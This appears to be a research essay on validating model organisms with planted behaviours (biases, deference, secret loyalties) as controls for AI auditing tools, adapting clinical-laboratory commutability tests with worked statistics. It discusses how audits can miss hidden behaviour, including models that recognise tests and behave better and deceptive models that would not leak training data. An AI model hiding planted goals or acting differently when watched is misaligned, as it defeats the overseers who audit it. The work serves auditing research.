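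These results come from different models, behaviours and kinds of added data, so they do not support a general rule for or against mixing. An auditor can first check whether a control has readable traces. If it does, the auditor can add unrelated data and repeat all the measurements to see whether the traces have weakened and what else has changed. Using the base model's own replies to unrelated prompts might avoid introducing a different style, but neither study tried this.

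### Whether closeness to the base model predicts audit results

Wang and colleagues reran parts of *The Model Organism Lottery* on 19 of its OLMo models and found that more lifelike controls tended to be easier to audit with the logit lens, not harder as one might expect. They compared models that had the same planted behaviour, using a rank correlation, which is 1 when two measures put the models in the same order and −1 when the orders are reversed. The amount of the behaviour that the logit lens revealed had a correlation of 0.76 with a model's general knowledge (95% confidence interval 0.39 to 0.92), 0.61 with its chat quality and 0.58 with its natural reasoning.

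These correlations may largely reflect the training method. The DPO models usually had better general knowledge and chat quality than the others, and the logit lens also revealed more in them. DPO could have caused both without either affecting the other. The retrained Pando models are better evidence that the host's health affects the logit lens, because both models in each pair share the same rule. However, the models in each pair also differ in training method.

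The link also disappeared when Wang and colleagues applied the lens to the difference between a model's activations and an earlier version's, rather than to the model's own activations. Activation oracles showed no clear link either way. For the submarine models, the two ways of using the lens ranked the training recipes in opposite orders. Szablewski and colleagues, who used differences, got their highest score from the model trained on demonstrations and their lowest from integrated DPO. When Wang and colleagues used the models' own activations, integrated DPO scored highest, at more than five times the score of the model trained on demonstrations. All of these scores were below 0.001, so even the highest was faint. But the reversal means that the same control can favour one version of a method and disadvantage another.

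Among the medical models, the Jacobian lens revealed more in the healthier models for race bias, but less for gender and age bias. For age bias, the correlation between how much the lens revealed and chat quality was −0.49.

Wang and colleagues also had an investigator agent audit all 163 models, with chat alone and with each of three internal tools. The agent's success depended far more on the type of bias than on how close the model was to the base model. When models chose the biased answer, their written reasoning relied on the patient's race in 79% of cases, on gender in 44% and on age in 9%. The agent's success followed the same order. Only one of the 60 correlations between the closeness measures and the agent's scores remained significant after correction for multiple tests.

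The closeness measures can therefore show that training has damaged a control, but not whether the damage makes a particular method look better or worse.

### The dispute over damaged model organisms

The amount of damage in the model organisms that auditors already use is disputed. In June 2026, Arcadia Alignment published an informal note, based on two to three weeks of work, on three public collections: a set of models trained to play characters such as a poet, a set of models with emergent misalignment, and AuditBench. Most of the models had kept their general knowledge, but many followed instructions less reliably than their base models, predicted web text less well, and made less consistent choices when asked about their preferences. None stayed close to its base model on all the measures.

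One AuditBench model, trained to defer to users, used the reasoning format correctly only 56% of the time, while its base model, Qwen3-14B, did so every time. In other cases the trained model left out the format's markers or began its reasoning with stray fragments of words. Another AuditBench model, trained to flatter, was asked what had inspired an author to write a book. It cited the communication patterns of PRISM-4, the fictional AI system from its training documents.

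One of AuditBench's makers replied in the comments that they had deliberately trained the Qwen models without reasoning, in a new format that lacked the reasoning markers, because it is harder to make a model keep a secret while it reasons in writing. This training probably explains the broken reasoning. The maker added that AuditBench's main results came from the Llama models.

The reply answers the point about reasoning well, at least for AuditBench's own results, but other researchers, including Kane and colleagues, use the Qwen versions. The reply also doesn't explain the leaked training data. Arcadia Alignment counted leaks only in Qwen models trained on synthetic documents, so the 15.2% rate may not apply to the Llama models. But assisted text completion works on the Llama models trained on documents, which suggests that they leak too.

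The commenter who found the evidence of general damage weak pointed out that a model trained for conversation may be worse at predicting web text without being a worse assistant. The commenter added that a model trained to answer as a poet can be expected to follow some instructions less exactly. These objections weaken the claim of general damage but do not apply to the leaks.

A further comment, from a small group of independent researchers, suggests how much leaks can distort a test. The group has a model organism write many continuations of short openings, then ranks them by how much more probable they are under the organism than under a trusted reference model. In many public model organisms, the top 10 or top 100 texts often reveal the planted behaviour, and some repeat training examples word for word. The group reports that an auditor given these texts detected the behaviour in 73%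 of cases on AuditBench, more than with any other tool tested so far, but warns that a future deceptive model would not leak this way. A method could therefore top the benchmark by exploiting a flaw that would be absent from the networks auditors most want to catch.

### A checklist for matching

An auditor who builds or borrows a model organism can check the following before using it:

1. **Starting model.** Build the control from the network under audit or its closest available relative. Use the same prompt format, and leave written reasoning on if the audited network uses it.
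2. **Breadth of training.** Compare the variety of the control's training data with what is known about the audited network's.
3. **Behaviour.** Measure how often it appears with its trigger and without it.
4. **Abilities.** Compare general knowledge, chat quality, instruction-following and accuracy in the relevant subject with the base model's.
5. **Reasoning.** Test whether a judge can tell the control's written reasoning from the base model's on unrelated problems.
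6. **Activations.** Look for the training topic in activation differences on unrelated text.
7. **Leaks.** Generate text from unrelated prompts and search it for names and phrases from the training data.

If the auditor changes the recipe to fix a failure in one of these checks, they need to repeat the others, because adding chat data, for example, can improve one property and damage another.

The checklist's main weakness is that it covers only what auditors know how to measure. Both Wang and colleagues and Arcadia Alignment warn that a builder could optimise for such measures without making the model any more realistic. The checks also mostly compare the control with its own base model, which lacks the behaviour. They do not compare it with a network that acquired the behaviour in ordinary training, which may represent the behaviour quite differently. Zhang and colleagues' purified troponin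 was in human serum, at concentrations found in patients, yet it behaved unlike patients' troponin for four of the six pairs of tests.

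## How a laboratory tests whether a control behaves like real samples

To test whether a control behaves like real samples, a laboratory measures the control and a set of patients' samples with two methods. It then checks whether the difference between the two methods' results is about the same for the control as for the patients' samples. The laboratory needs this test because it can't tell from a control's ingredients alone how the control will behave. The test doesn't require knowing the true concentration in any sample, so auditors could try the same design on ordinary networks.

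Horowitz and Roberts, in *Proficiency Testing*, give an example from a US vitamin D survey. On a processed survey sample, laboratories using one method averaged 119.8 nanograms per millilitre, and those using another averaged 51.2. On fresh frozen serum, the averages were 23.5 and 30.1 respectively. The first method read more than twice as high as the second on the processed sample but about a fifth lower on the serum. The processed sample was therefore a poor guide to how the methods compare on patient samples, though these figures do not show which method was right.

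### The model and the measurements

The International Federation of Clinical Chemistry and Laboratory Medicine (IFCC) recommends a formal version of this comparison. Nilsson, Budd and colleagues (2017), in *IFCC Working Group Recommendations for Assessing Commutability Part 2*, start from a model of why methods x and y give different results on the same sample:

y − x = b + d + e(y) − e(x)

- b is the average difference between the methods on real samples. It may change gradually with concentration.
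- d is an extra difference peculiar to one sample, for example because the patient takes a drug that affects only one method.
- e(x) and e(y) are the random errors of the two methods.

Measuring a sample repeatedly averages out the random errors but leaves d unchanged, because the drug is still in the sample each time. To average out d, the laboratory has to measure many different samples.

The design therefore calls for at least 30 patients' samples, each measured three times in a row by both methods. Two repeats would be enough for the calculation, but with three the laboratory can discard one bad result without losing the sample. The laboratory runs the samples in an order unrelated to their concentrations, so that drift during the run does not look like an effect of concentration. It also measures the control three times in a row at each of five or more positions spread through the run,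 to see how much the result depends on position. With one control, this comes to at least 105 measurements per method.

Miller and colleagues advise leaving out samples known to contain interfering substances or unusual molecular forms if these affect most of the methods. They also exclude methods that are too imprecise or that respond too strongly to other substances. The result therefore applies to typical patients and reasonably good methods. If the differences between methods form two groups, such as one for healthy donors and one for ill donors, Nilsson and colleagues recommend assessing the control against each group, because the overall average would describe neither.

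For each sample, the laboratory averages the repeats and subtracts one method's result from the other's. Let B(CS) be the mean difference for the patients' samples (clinical samples) and B(RM) the difference for the control (the reference material). The study estimates

d(RM) = B(RM) − B(CS).

In an invented example, method y reads 12% higher than method x on patients' samples and 16% higher on the control, so d(RM) is 4%. If method x reads everything 5 points too low, B(RM) and B(CS) are both 5 points too high and the error cancels, so the laboratory does not need the true values. But an error that affects only the control also cancels if it affects both methods equally, as with the freeze-dried C-reactive protein.

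### The uncertainty and the three verdicts

A small d(RM) could be luck, so the laboratory also calculates its uncertainty:

u = √[(s²x + s²y)/p + s²B/n]

Here sx and sy are the standard deviations of the control's average results across its p positions, one for each method. sB is the standard deviation of the differences between methods across the n patients' samples. The first term under the root is the uncertainty about the control, and the second is the uncertainty about the patients' average.

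If sx and sy are both 2%, p is 5, sB is 6% and n is 30, the two terms are 1.6 and 1.2, and u is 1.67%. Nilsson and colleagues multiply u by 1.9 to get the expanded uncertainty U, here 3.2%. The laboratory then compares the interval from d(RM) − U to d(RM) + U with the tolerance C, set before the study. With C at 10%, three controls might give the following results.

| d(RM) (%) | Interval (%) | Verdict |
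|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.8 to 7.2 | Commutable, because the whole interval is within ±10 |
| 9 | 5.8 to 12.2 | Inconclusive, because the interval crosses 10 |
| 15 | 11.8 to 18.2 | Non-commutable, because the whole interval is outside ±10 |

The factor of 1.9 gives an interval with at least 90% coverage, which limits the chance of passing a control just outside the tolerance to about 5%. It also means that some acceptable controls do not pass. In this example, a control with a true difference of 7% would get an inconclusive result slightly more than half the time.

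Nilsson and colleagues want U to be at most half of C, and if U is larger than C, no control can pass. A laboratory that needs a smaller U could double the number of positions to 10, which would reduce U from 3.2% to 2.7%, or double the number of patients' samples, which would reduce it to 2.8%. Measuring each patient's sample more times would hardly help. If single measurements scatter by 3% in each method, random error after three repeats accounts for only 6 of the 36 in s²B, so even unlimited repeats would only reduce U to 3.1%.

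A control may still be usable after an inconclusive result. The vitamin D paper *Commutability assessment of new standard reference materials* describes later IFCC advice on six such cases. If d(RM) is within the tolerance and only a small part of the interval is outside it, the control's error will probably not push the uncertainty of patients' results above the permitted maximum. It probably will if a larger part is outside.

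If a control is meant for several methods, the laboratory has to repeat this test for every pair of them. Nine methods make 36 pairs, but if a reference method exists, the laboratory can compare each of the nine with it and needs only nine comparisons. Nilsson and colleagues describe a control that fails in every pair that includes one particular method and passes in nearly all the others. Laboratories can still use such a control for the remaining methods. Miller and colleagues set no minimum share of methods for which a control must pass, and suggest considering how many patients are tested with each method.

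A control that passes can help bring different methods into closer agreement. *Assessment of WHO 07/202 reference material and human serum pools for commutability* tested a World Health Organization standard for soluble transferrin receptor, a protein used to diagnose iron deficiency. The standard met the tolerance for all six methods. Results on individual patients' samples differed between methods by 1.6 to 8.1 milligrams per litre before the manufacturers calibrated their methods with the standard, and by 0.5 to 2.0 afterward.

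### Why the older test can reward imprecise methods

Many laboratories still use an older test based on a prediction interval. They measure patients' samples with two methods, plot one set of results against the other, fit a line, and draw limits that should contain 95% of further patients' samples. A control passes if it falls within the limits. *Exploring the standardization of human nasal antibody measurements* used this test with 30 nasal swabs. Two candidate standards fell within the limits, but serum at its higher concentration fell well outside.

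The table shows how much these limits widen as the patients' results scatter more, and compares the two tests for three pairs of methods. The other figures are the same as in the earlier example. For simplicity, the average difference between the methods is the same at every concentration.

| Scatter among patients' samples, sB (%) | Prediction limits (%) | Control that differs by 5% | Control that differs by 15% |
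|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | ±4.2 | Fails the older test, commutable by the IFCC's | Fails the older test, non-commutable by the IFCC's |
| 6 | ±12.5 | Passes, commutable | Fails, non-commutable |
| 10 | ±20.8 | Passes, commutable | Passes, non-commutable |

With the best pair of methods, the older test rejects a control that is good enough for its purpose, but with the worst pair it accepts one that exceeds the tolerance by 50%.

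Miller and colleagues illustrate the effect of the IFCC's fixed tolerance with five controls. With two precise methods, three controls were commutable and two were not. When a noisier method replaced one of those methods, three of the five verdicts became inconclusive.

Nilsson and colleagues also object to the logic of the older test. It assumes that the control behaves like the patients' samples and rejects the control only if the data contradict this. But failing to find a difference doesn't show that the difference is small, especially in a noisy study. The test also doesn't account for the uncertainty of the control's own result. A control whose true difference is exactly on the limit has about a 50% chance of passing. Because the limits exclude 5% of patients' samples by design, a control that behaves just like them should fail with about one of every 20 pairs of methods tested.

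### When no real samples lie near the control's level

Two methods may agree at low concentrations and disagree at high ones, so the laboratory has to compare the control with patients' samples at a similar level. If the average difference between the methods is the same at all concentrations, the laboratory can use every sample. If the difference is constant only around the control's level, it uses the samples in that range. If the difference rises or falls steadily, it takes equal numbers of samples from just above and just below the control. It then estimates the scatter in the difference by comparing neighbouring samples, so that the trend does not inflate sB.

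Nilsson and colleagues do not allow a verdict if few or no patients' samples lie near the control's level. A laboratory could extend a curve from its other samples to that level, but it would have little or no data there to check the curve. Nilsson and colleagues also forbid using a curve to bridge a gap in the middle of the range.

A control can look worse than it is when its concentration differs from that of the real samples. *Using native human sera to assess the suitability of external quality assessment*, a German study of hormone tests, compared processed control samples with fresh serum and set a tolerance of 15% for testosterone. For the Tosoh test, the two kinds of sample differed by 29.9%. Among samples with 10 to 25 nanomoles per litre, the difference fell to 14.6%, just inside the tolerance. Earlier data had shown that this test reads too low at low concentrations and too high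 at high ones. About half of the control's apparent fault therefore disappeared once the concentrations were similar, although this result comes from a single survey.

The vitamin D survey would not meet the IFCC's rule either. Every method gave a result of 51 or more for the processed sample, while results for the fresh serum were about 24 to 30. Some of the disagreement between methods on the processed sample might therefore also occur with samples from patients who have high vitamin D levels.

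### Survey samples that misled laboratories

In proficiency testing, also called external quality assessment, an organiser sends the same sample to many laboratories and grades their results. A non-commutable sample can make accurate laboratories look wrong. *Matrix effects on proficiency testing materials* (Naito, Kwak and colleagues, 1993) documented this for cholesterol tests in 112 laboratories of the US Department of Veterans Affairs. The laboratories had all standardised their tests to within 3% of a reference method on fresh serum. Each laboratory measured fresh serum and samples from a 1990 national survey in the same run.

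The laboratories remained accurate on the fresh serum. On the survey samples, six of the eight main groups of instruments showed significant errors.

| Instruments | Error caused by the survey samples (%) |
|---|---|
| du Pont Dimension | −8.9 |
| Beckman CX4, CX5 and CX7 | −5.5 |
| Instrumentation Laboratory Monarch | −3.1 |
| Baxter Paramax | −2.4 |
| Abbott Spectrum | −0.3 |
| Hitachi/BMD 704 to 747 | +0.4 |
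| Technicon SMAC and RA | +1.3 |
| Kodak Ektachem 400, 500 and 700 | +4.4 |

A laboratory with a Dimension and one with an Ektachem would have appeared to disagree by about 13 percentage points, even though both measured patients' cholesterol correctly. Recalibrating the Dimension to match the survey would have made its patients' results almost 10% too high.

Organisers often avoid this problem by grading each laboratory against others that use the same method. But as Horowitz and Roberts point out, a laboratory can match its group perfectly even when the whole group is wrong. In one survey that used real serum from a woman, the true testosterone level was 7.4 nanograms per decilitre, but two groups of laboratories averaged 33.4 and 20.2.

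A poor control can also hide an error. In the German hormone study, laboratories using Siemens's IMMULITE test measured testosterone 28.4% too low on fresh serum but only 3.6% too low on the processed samples. Anyone who looked only at the processed samples would have thought the test nearly correct. A hidden error is more dangerous than a false alarm, because a false alarm gives the laboratory a reason to investigate.

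For proficiency samples, Sandberg, Fauskanger and colleagues (2023), in *Recommendations for setting a criterion and assessing commutability of sample materials used*, return to the prediction interval but require that any difference in how the two methods respond to substances other than the measurand be small compared with the error the survey allows. Without this condition, methods that react to many other substances would produce wide limits and let poor samples through. The prediction interval is easier to defend here than for a calibrator, because a proficiency sample only has to behave like one more patient's sample, while an error in a calibrator affects every patient's result.

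### Replacement batches and changed methods

A control may behave like real samples in one batch but not in the next. Vierbaum, Kaiser and colleagues (2026), in *Strengthening the interpretation of longitudinal EQA data*, followed seven batches of processed serum through eight surveys. For creatinine, a marker of kidney function, two groups of laboratories with Beckman Coulter instruments were within 3% of the true value on fresh serum. On three batches from one manufacturer, their results were as much as 22% too high in one group and 24% too high in the other. The survey allowed an error of 20%, so a laboratory could have failed it while measuring patients' samples correctly. The direct comparison with fresh serum had missed the problem because it included only batches from another manufacturer.

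Running a full study for each new batch might delay the replacement or lead the producer to cancel it. *Recommendations for assessing commutability of a replacement batch of a secondary calibrator* (Deprez, Johansen and colleagues, 2025) therefore allows a shorter comparison with the original batch. The original must have passed a full study and remained stable, the methods must be essentially unchanged, and the producer must have made the new batch from similar raw materials in the same way. If the original passed only a prediction-interval test, the producer may need to reanalyse the data or run a new full study.

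The laboratory measures the old and new batches alternately with each method, and the new batch passes if the whole confidence interval for the difference between them is within the tolerance. The number of measurements needed depends on how precise the methods are. If single measurements scatter by half the tolerance, 12 measurements of each batch with each method give a 90% chance of passing an equivalent batch. If they scatter by the full tolerance, the same chance requires 44 of each.

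In the same run, the laboratory measures at least three patients' samples or pools, 5 to 10 times each, to check that the original batch still behaves as it did. These samples are too few to prove that the new batch is commutable, but if it clearly disagrees with any of them, the laboratory has to investigate before accepting it.

Deprez and colleagues require every comparison to include a batch that has passed a full study. If a producer compared each batch only with the one before it, small differences could add up. With a tolerance of 10%, three replacements that each differed from the previous batch by 4% in the same direction could all pass, but the last would differ from the original by 12%.

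A change in the method can also invalidate an earlier finding about whether a control behaves like patients' samples. Laboratories routinely measure controls when they start a new lot of reagents, to check that patients' results have not shifted. *Commutability limitations influence quality control results with different reagent lots* compared the shifts in control results with the shifts in patients' results. The two differed significantly in about 41% of cases overall, including 37.7% of those where the control result had moved by less than one standard deviation and 57.0% of those where it had moved further. A laboratory that relied on the controls could have corrected for a shift that was absent from patients' results or missed one that was present.

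Miller and colleagues accept that most studies can test only one lot of reagents and one instrument per method, and that users have to assume other lots and instruments will behave similarly. They ask producers to record the instrument models and lot numbers for which they demonstrated commutability, and to repeat the study after a substantial change such as a new reagent formula. If a control has a known, constant error with one method, the manufacturer can sometimes correct for it, but only for that method.

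## Compare controls with ordinary networks

An auditor can adapt this laboratory test to neural networks by replacing the patients' samples with a panel of ordinary networks and the laboratory's methods with two audit methods. No full study of this kind seems to exist for neural networks, although someone may have published one under another name. The closest studies compare how methods for finding circuits (the components and connections that carry out a task) perform on test models and on ordinarily trained ones.

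### Choosing the methods, the panel and the controls

The two methods have to score the same property on the same scale. For example, both could measure deference, meaning how often a model gives in when a user insists on a wrong answer. A questioning agent could hold 200 such conversations with the model and report the share in which the model gave in. A linear probe could read the model's activations just before each reply in 200 similar conversations and report the share in which it predicts that the model will give in. The auditor can then subtract one result from the other.

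Two methods that appear to measure the same thing can measure different things. In *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) describe two peer-reviewed studies that reached contradictory conclusions about the same mechanism in a neural network. A third study found both partly correct, but their results were not comparable because they used different experimental methods. Lan and colleagues also warn that switching from a model's raw scores to its probabilities can change which components seem most important. The auditor should therefore write down the property, the kind of prompt and the scale before choosing the methods.

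The ordinary networks should have the property to different degrees, and some should have it about as strongly as the control does. This design suits deference, because many ordinary models give in to users some of the time, but not secret loyalties, because an auditor would struggle to find 30 ordinary networks that have one.

The panel may also contain distinct groups. For example, the difference between the methods' results might not be the same for models that reason in writing before they reply as for models that do not. The auditor would then have to compare the control with each group separately, as a laboratory does with healthy and ill donors.

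According to Nilsson and colleagues, there is often no reasonable alternative to excluding unexplained outliers, provided they make up less than about 10% of the samples. Auditors have more reason to be careful, because a network on which the two methods disagree sharply may have something unusual about it that only one method detects, and audits are meant to find such things. The auditor can leave that network out of the average but should report it and investigate.

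The number of networks needed depends on how much the results scatter, which the auditor can learn from a small pilot study. *Impact of the manufacturing process on the commutability of erythropoietin control materials*, a study of a hormone that stimulates red blood cell production, measured 27 patient samples with three methods and then simulated studies of different sizes. A study needed 80 patient samples and 40 measurements of the control to give a control that differed by 10% about an 80% chance of passing with a tolerance of 20%. Few auditors could find 80 suitable networks, but they can reuse the ones they find. Miller and colleagues advise laboratories to keep portions of their patient samples for testing new methods later, and stored weights, unlike serum, do not deteriorate.

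### A worked example in log-odds

Shares are awkward to subtract because they have little room to move near 0% and 100%. A more sensitive method might report 60% where another reports 50%, but only 3% where the other reports 2%. Log-odds put these differences on a similar footing. The log-odds of a share p are

ln(p / (1 − p)),

so 50% becomes 0, 90% becomes 2.2 and 10% becomes −2.2. Both of the differences just mentioned come to about 0.4. Nilsson and colleagues recommend a similar step for concentrations, which is to take logarithms if that makes the scatter more even across the range. Shares of exactly 0% or 100% have no finite log-odds, so the auditor can add half a conversation to both counts (gave in and did not) before calculating.

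Suppose the auditor gets these results for the agent and the probe. The numbers are invented, and each difference is the probe's log-odds minus the agent's.

| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Ordinary networks in the panel | 36 |
| Mean difference on ordinary networks | 0.2 |
| Standard deviation of that difference across networks, sB | 0.6 |
| Runs of each method on the control | 5 |
| Standard deviation between runs, for each method | 0.2 |
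| Mean difference on the control | 1.4 |
| Tolerance, C | 0.7 |

A tolerance of 0.7 allows the control to shift the odds by a factor of about two. With the laboratory's formula, the standard uncertainty is

u = √[(0.2² + 0.2²)/5 + 0.6²/36] = √(0.016 + 0.010) = 0.16,

and multiplying by 1.9 gives U = 0.31. This is less than half of C, so the study is precise enough by the laboratory's standard. The control's difference exceeds the panel's by d = 1.4 − 0.2 = 1.2, with an interval from 0.89 to 1.51. The whole interval lies above 0.7, so the control is non-commutable for this pair of methods.

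When the agent reports a share of 30%, the probe would typically report 34% on an ordinary network, but 63% on the control. An auditor who tested the methods only on the control would wrongly expect the probe to pick up about twice as much deference as the agent on ordinary networks.

This study could easily reject a bad control but would often fail to approve a fairly good one. A control whose true difference from the panel was 0.35, half the tolerance, would pass only about 61% of the time. With 13 runs of the control instead of 5, it would pass about 80% of the time. Running a control more times is probably easier than adding more ordinary networks.

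Nilsson and colleagues justify the factor of 1.9 only for studies with at least 12 real samples and at least two controls. One control gives a poor estimate of the spread between runs, so the auditor should include a second even if only one is of interest.

The auditor also has to choose the statistical rule in advance, because the choice of rule can change the result. In *Comparability of thyroid-stimulating hormone immunoassays using fresh frozen human sera*, the same control materials were commutable for three of seven pairs of tests under an older standard and for five of seven under the IFCC's.

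### What counts as a replicate

If an auditor reruns the same prompts through the same model with no randomness in its replies, the spread between runs will be zero, but only because nothing was allowed to vary. In a useful replicate, the auditor draws new conversations, samples new replies from the model and, when testing a probe, refits it on a new sample of labelled examples.

Networks that rarely show the property need to be tested on more conversations. With 200 conversations, sampling error gives the log-odds a standard deviation of about 0.15 if the network shows the property in 30% of them, and 0.32 if it does so in 5%. At 5%, the auditor would need more than 500 conversations to bring the standard deviation down to 0.2.

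The auditor should also spread the control's runs through the study, as laboratories do. If the questioning agent runs on a company's servers, the company may update it during the study. An auditor who measured all the ordinary networks before the update and the control after it would mistake the change in the agent for a property of the control.

These runs all test a single published model organism, so repeating them can show whether that model is a suitable control, but not whether its training recipe produces suitable controls. To test the recipe, the auditor has to use it to train several models with different random seeds and treat each model as one replicate.

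Results can vary a lot from seed to seed. Gupta and colleagues trained models for seven InterpBench tasks with ten seeds each, stopping after 20 passes through the data. Across seeds, the share of swaps with the intended effect had an average standard deviation of about 9 percentage points, though it hardly varied for some tasks and varied considerably for others. Some models had not finished training, so completed models might differ less.

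In the worked example, suppose the auditor retrains the control five times, and the difference between the two methods still has a mean of 1.4, with a standard deviation of 0.6 across the five models. The interval for d widens to 0.66–1.74 and now crosses the tolerance, so the verdict is inconclusive for the recipe, even though it was clear for the original model. With ten retrained models and the same spread, the interval would be 0.79–1.61, and the auditor could reject the recipe as well.

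### InterpBench's realism check

Gupta and colleagues tested whether ACDC, a circuit-finding method, behaves similarly on their InterpBench models and on ordinarily trained transformers. For several tasks, they prepared a compiled model, an InterpBench model and a model trained only to give the right answers, all of the same size. ACDC intervenes on connections and discards those with little effect, using an adjustable threshold for how much to discard. At each threshold, the researchers replaced the activations of the discarded components with their averages and measured the model's accuracy.

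If two versions respond alike, their accuracy should rise and fall together as the threshold changes. The correlations with the ordinarily trained models, averaged over five tasks, were as follows.

| Type of model | Correlation with ordinarily trained models |
|---|---|
| Compiled by Tracr | 0.57 |
| InterpBench, with the strict penalty | 0.80 |
| Same training without the strict penalty | 0.86 |

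Models trained without the strict penalty on components outside the intended circuit resembled ordinarily trained ones slightly more, but their circuits were often wrong. This would be another case where greater certainty about the circuit makes a model less realistic, though Gupta and colleagues consider the gap between 0.80 and 0.86 too small to support a substantial claim.

The weights show a similar pattern. For the program that calculates the fraction of x's, Gupta and colleagues measured how much each model's distribution of weights in one layer differed from that of the ordinarily trained model. The compiled model scored 6.87 and the InterpBench model 0.16, where zero means the distributions are identical.

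The check is good evidence that InterpBench models are more realistic than compiled ones, but it falls short of a commutability study. A correlation would not reveal a constant difference, because it would stay at 1 even if accuracy were 20 points lower on one model at every threshold. The ordinarily trained models were also tiny single-task networks, so they are weak evidence about language models. Finally, commutability needs two methods, and Gupta and colleagues ran five circuit-finding methods on the InterpBench models but only ACDC on the ordinarily trained ones. Running one of the other four on the ordinarily trained models would have supplied the comparison.

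*Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) builds on InterpBench to test whether AI agents can explain what the parts of a circuit do, so it still matters whether results on InterpBench carry over to ordinary networks.

### MIB: the same methods on a control and on four language models

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) come closer to the full design in *MIB*, a benchmark for methods that study the internals of language models. They trained a control by InterpBench's method to identify which of two people in a sentence is receiving something. They then ran the same circuit-finding methods on this control and on four ordinary language models doing the same task.

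Most of these methods estimate how much the answer would change if one part of the network behaved as it does on an altered sentence. Activation patching makes each replacement and measures the effect, which is slow. Attribution patching estimates the effect from gradients, for connections or for individual neurons, and some versions average several gradients to improve accuracy. A method called information flow routes keeps a connection if the output of one component closely resembles the input of the next, without making any replacements.

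Mueller and colleagues know the intended circuit in the control, so they can calculate how often a method scores a connection inside the circuit above one outside it. A perfect method scores 1 and guessing scores about 0.5. Nobody knows the true circuit in the ordinary models, so for those the researchers keep only the highest-scoring connections, at several circuit sizes, and measure how much the reduced model's preference for the right name differs from the complete model's. A score of 0 means no difference. The table shows the seven methods they ran on all five models, with random scores for comparison.

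| Method | Control (higher is better) | GPT-2 (lower is better) | Qwen-2.5 | Gemma-2 | Llama-3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connections, gradients averaged over activations | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Connections, replacement by average activations | 0.78 | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.04 |
| Connections, single gradient | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| Connections, gradients averaged over inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
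| Information flow routes | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| Neurons, averaged gradients | 0.62 | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.19 |
| Neurons, single gradient | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.37 | 0.29 |
| Random scores | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.74 |

The two kinds of score have different units, but their rankings of the methods can still be compared. Rank correlations calculated from this table are between 0.93 and 1.00 for any two ordinary models, so the methods rank in nearly the same order on all of them. The correlation between the control and an ordinary model is only moderate, between 0.47 and 0.67 depending on the model.

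One method, information flow routes, accounts for some of the disagreement. It ties for fourth place on the control but comes last on every ordinary model, and it does worse than random scores on Gemma and Llama. Without it, the correlations between the control and the ordinary models rise to between 0.52 and 0.77. The method that replaces activations with their averages also does better on the control, where it comes second.

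These figures are suggestive at best. With seven methods, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.79 to differ significantly from zero. More importantly, the comparison changes both the model and the score. A method could find most of the intended connections but miss a few that the model needs. It would then do well on one score and badly on the other. Mueller and colleagues could separate the effect of the score from that of the model by also calculating the second score on the control, since it does not require a known circuit.

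Activation patching, which was too slow for the two larger models, showed the most striking reversal. It was the best method on GPT-2, with a score of 0.02, but scored 0.28 on the control, worse than random. Gupta and colleagues had argued that methods that cannot find the right circuits in InterpBench will not give faithful results on the most advanced language models. GPT-2 is old and small, but this result still casts doubt on their argument. Mueller and colleagues suggest that the method may have performed worse because they ran it on fewer examples to save time.

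Activation patching also did poorly on Qwen, with a score of 0.49, so a comparison with GPT-2 alone would have been misleading. A later competition produced a similar case. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes eight methods that three teams submitted to MIB and gives scores for five. One of the five, which traces whole paths through a network, scored 0.02 on GPT-2 and 0.57 on Qwen. When scores vary this much between ordinary networks, an auditor needs many networks to estimate the average difference between two methods. MIB has four, and the paper gives no control scores for the new methods.

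### Limits of the method

#### Shared blind spots

A control can pass this test even if both methods work much worse on ordinary networks. Suppose two questioning agents each detect 80% of the deference in a control, but only 20% in ordinary models because they often recognise the test and behave better. The agents would agree with each other on both the control and the ordinary networks, so d would be zero and the control would pass. Miller and colleagues say that a commutability study is not meant to assess whether methods respond only to the measurand, which laboratories have to check separately.

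A passing control therefore supports a claim about how two methods compare on ordinary networks, but not about how many cases either method misses. To estimate how many cases a method misses, the auditor needs independent evidence that at least one of the two is accurate on ordinary networks.

Circuit-finding methods may share such a blind spot. Mueller and colleagues point out that activation patching and attribution patching both estimate the effect of each connection separately, which may not predict the effect of changing several together. If either of two connections can compensate for the loss of the other, removing just one has little effect, and both methods may miss them. Pairing methods that work in different ways, such as an agent and a probe, reduces the risk of a shared blind spot but makes it harder to be sure that both measure the same property.

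#### Related networks

The worked example treats the 36 networks as independent, but they might come from six families of six, each descended from one base model. If the differences between the methods have a correlation of 0.4 within a family, the 36 networks carry as much information about the average as

36 / (1 + 5 × 0.4) = 12

independent ones. U then rises from 0.31 to 0.41. The control in the example would still fail, but a control with d = 0.35 would go from commutable to inconclusive. An auditor who ignored the relationships would approve it with too much confidence. Adding more descendants of the same six models would help little.

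#### One pair of methods

The verdict holds only for the pair of methods tested, so the control needs retesting if the auditor later replaces the probe with an activation oracle or changes the questioning agent's language model. Linsinger and colleagues consider this dependence especially relevant when a single procedure assigned a material's certified value. Most model organisms are in a similar position, because their expression rates come from asking them questions and judging the replies. A questioning agent works similarly, so its agreement with the stated rate is little evidence that a probe will also agree with that rate.

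#### Planted behaviours that are too strong

Many controls show their behaviour far more strongly than any ordinary network would. For example, the submarine models built from OLMo in *The Model Organism Lottery* mentioned submarines on at least about three quarters of military prompts. If no network in the panel came near that rate, the auditor could not reach a verdict, because the laboratory rules forbid extending the comparison beyond the real samples.

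The same problem can occur inside a network. Gupta and colleagues measured how often the output changes when they replace one component's activations with those from another sentence. In the InterpBench model for identifying the recipient, the median for components in the circuit was 99%. In GPT-2's proposed circuit for the same task it was 1.4%, and some components outside that circuit had more effect than some inside it. Component size may explain part of the difference, since each step of InterpBench's circuit occupies a whole layer, while GPT-2's circuit consists of single attention heads. Gupta and colleagues suggest that GPT-2 may also spread the task over many components that can partly replace each other. A method that succeeds when one component controls nearly every answer has not been tested on effects as small as GPT-2's. For planted behaviours, the auditor can try to reduce the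 difference by weakening the behaviour until the control falls within the panel's range.

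## Plant a known behaviour in the network under audit

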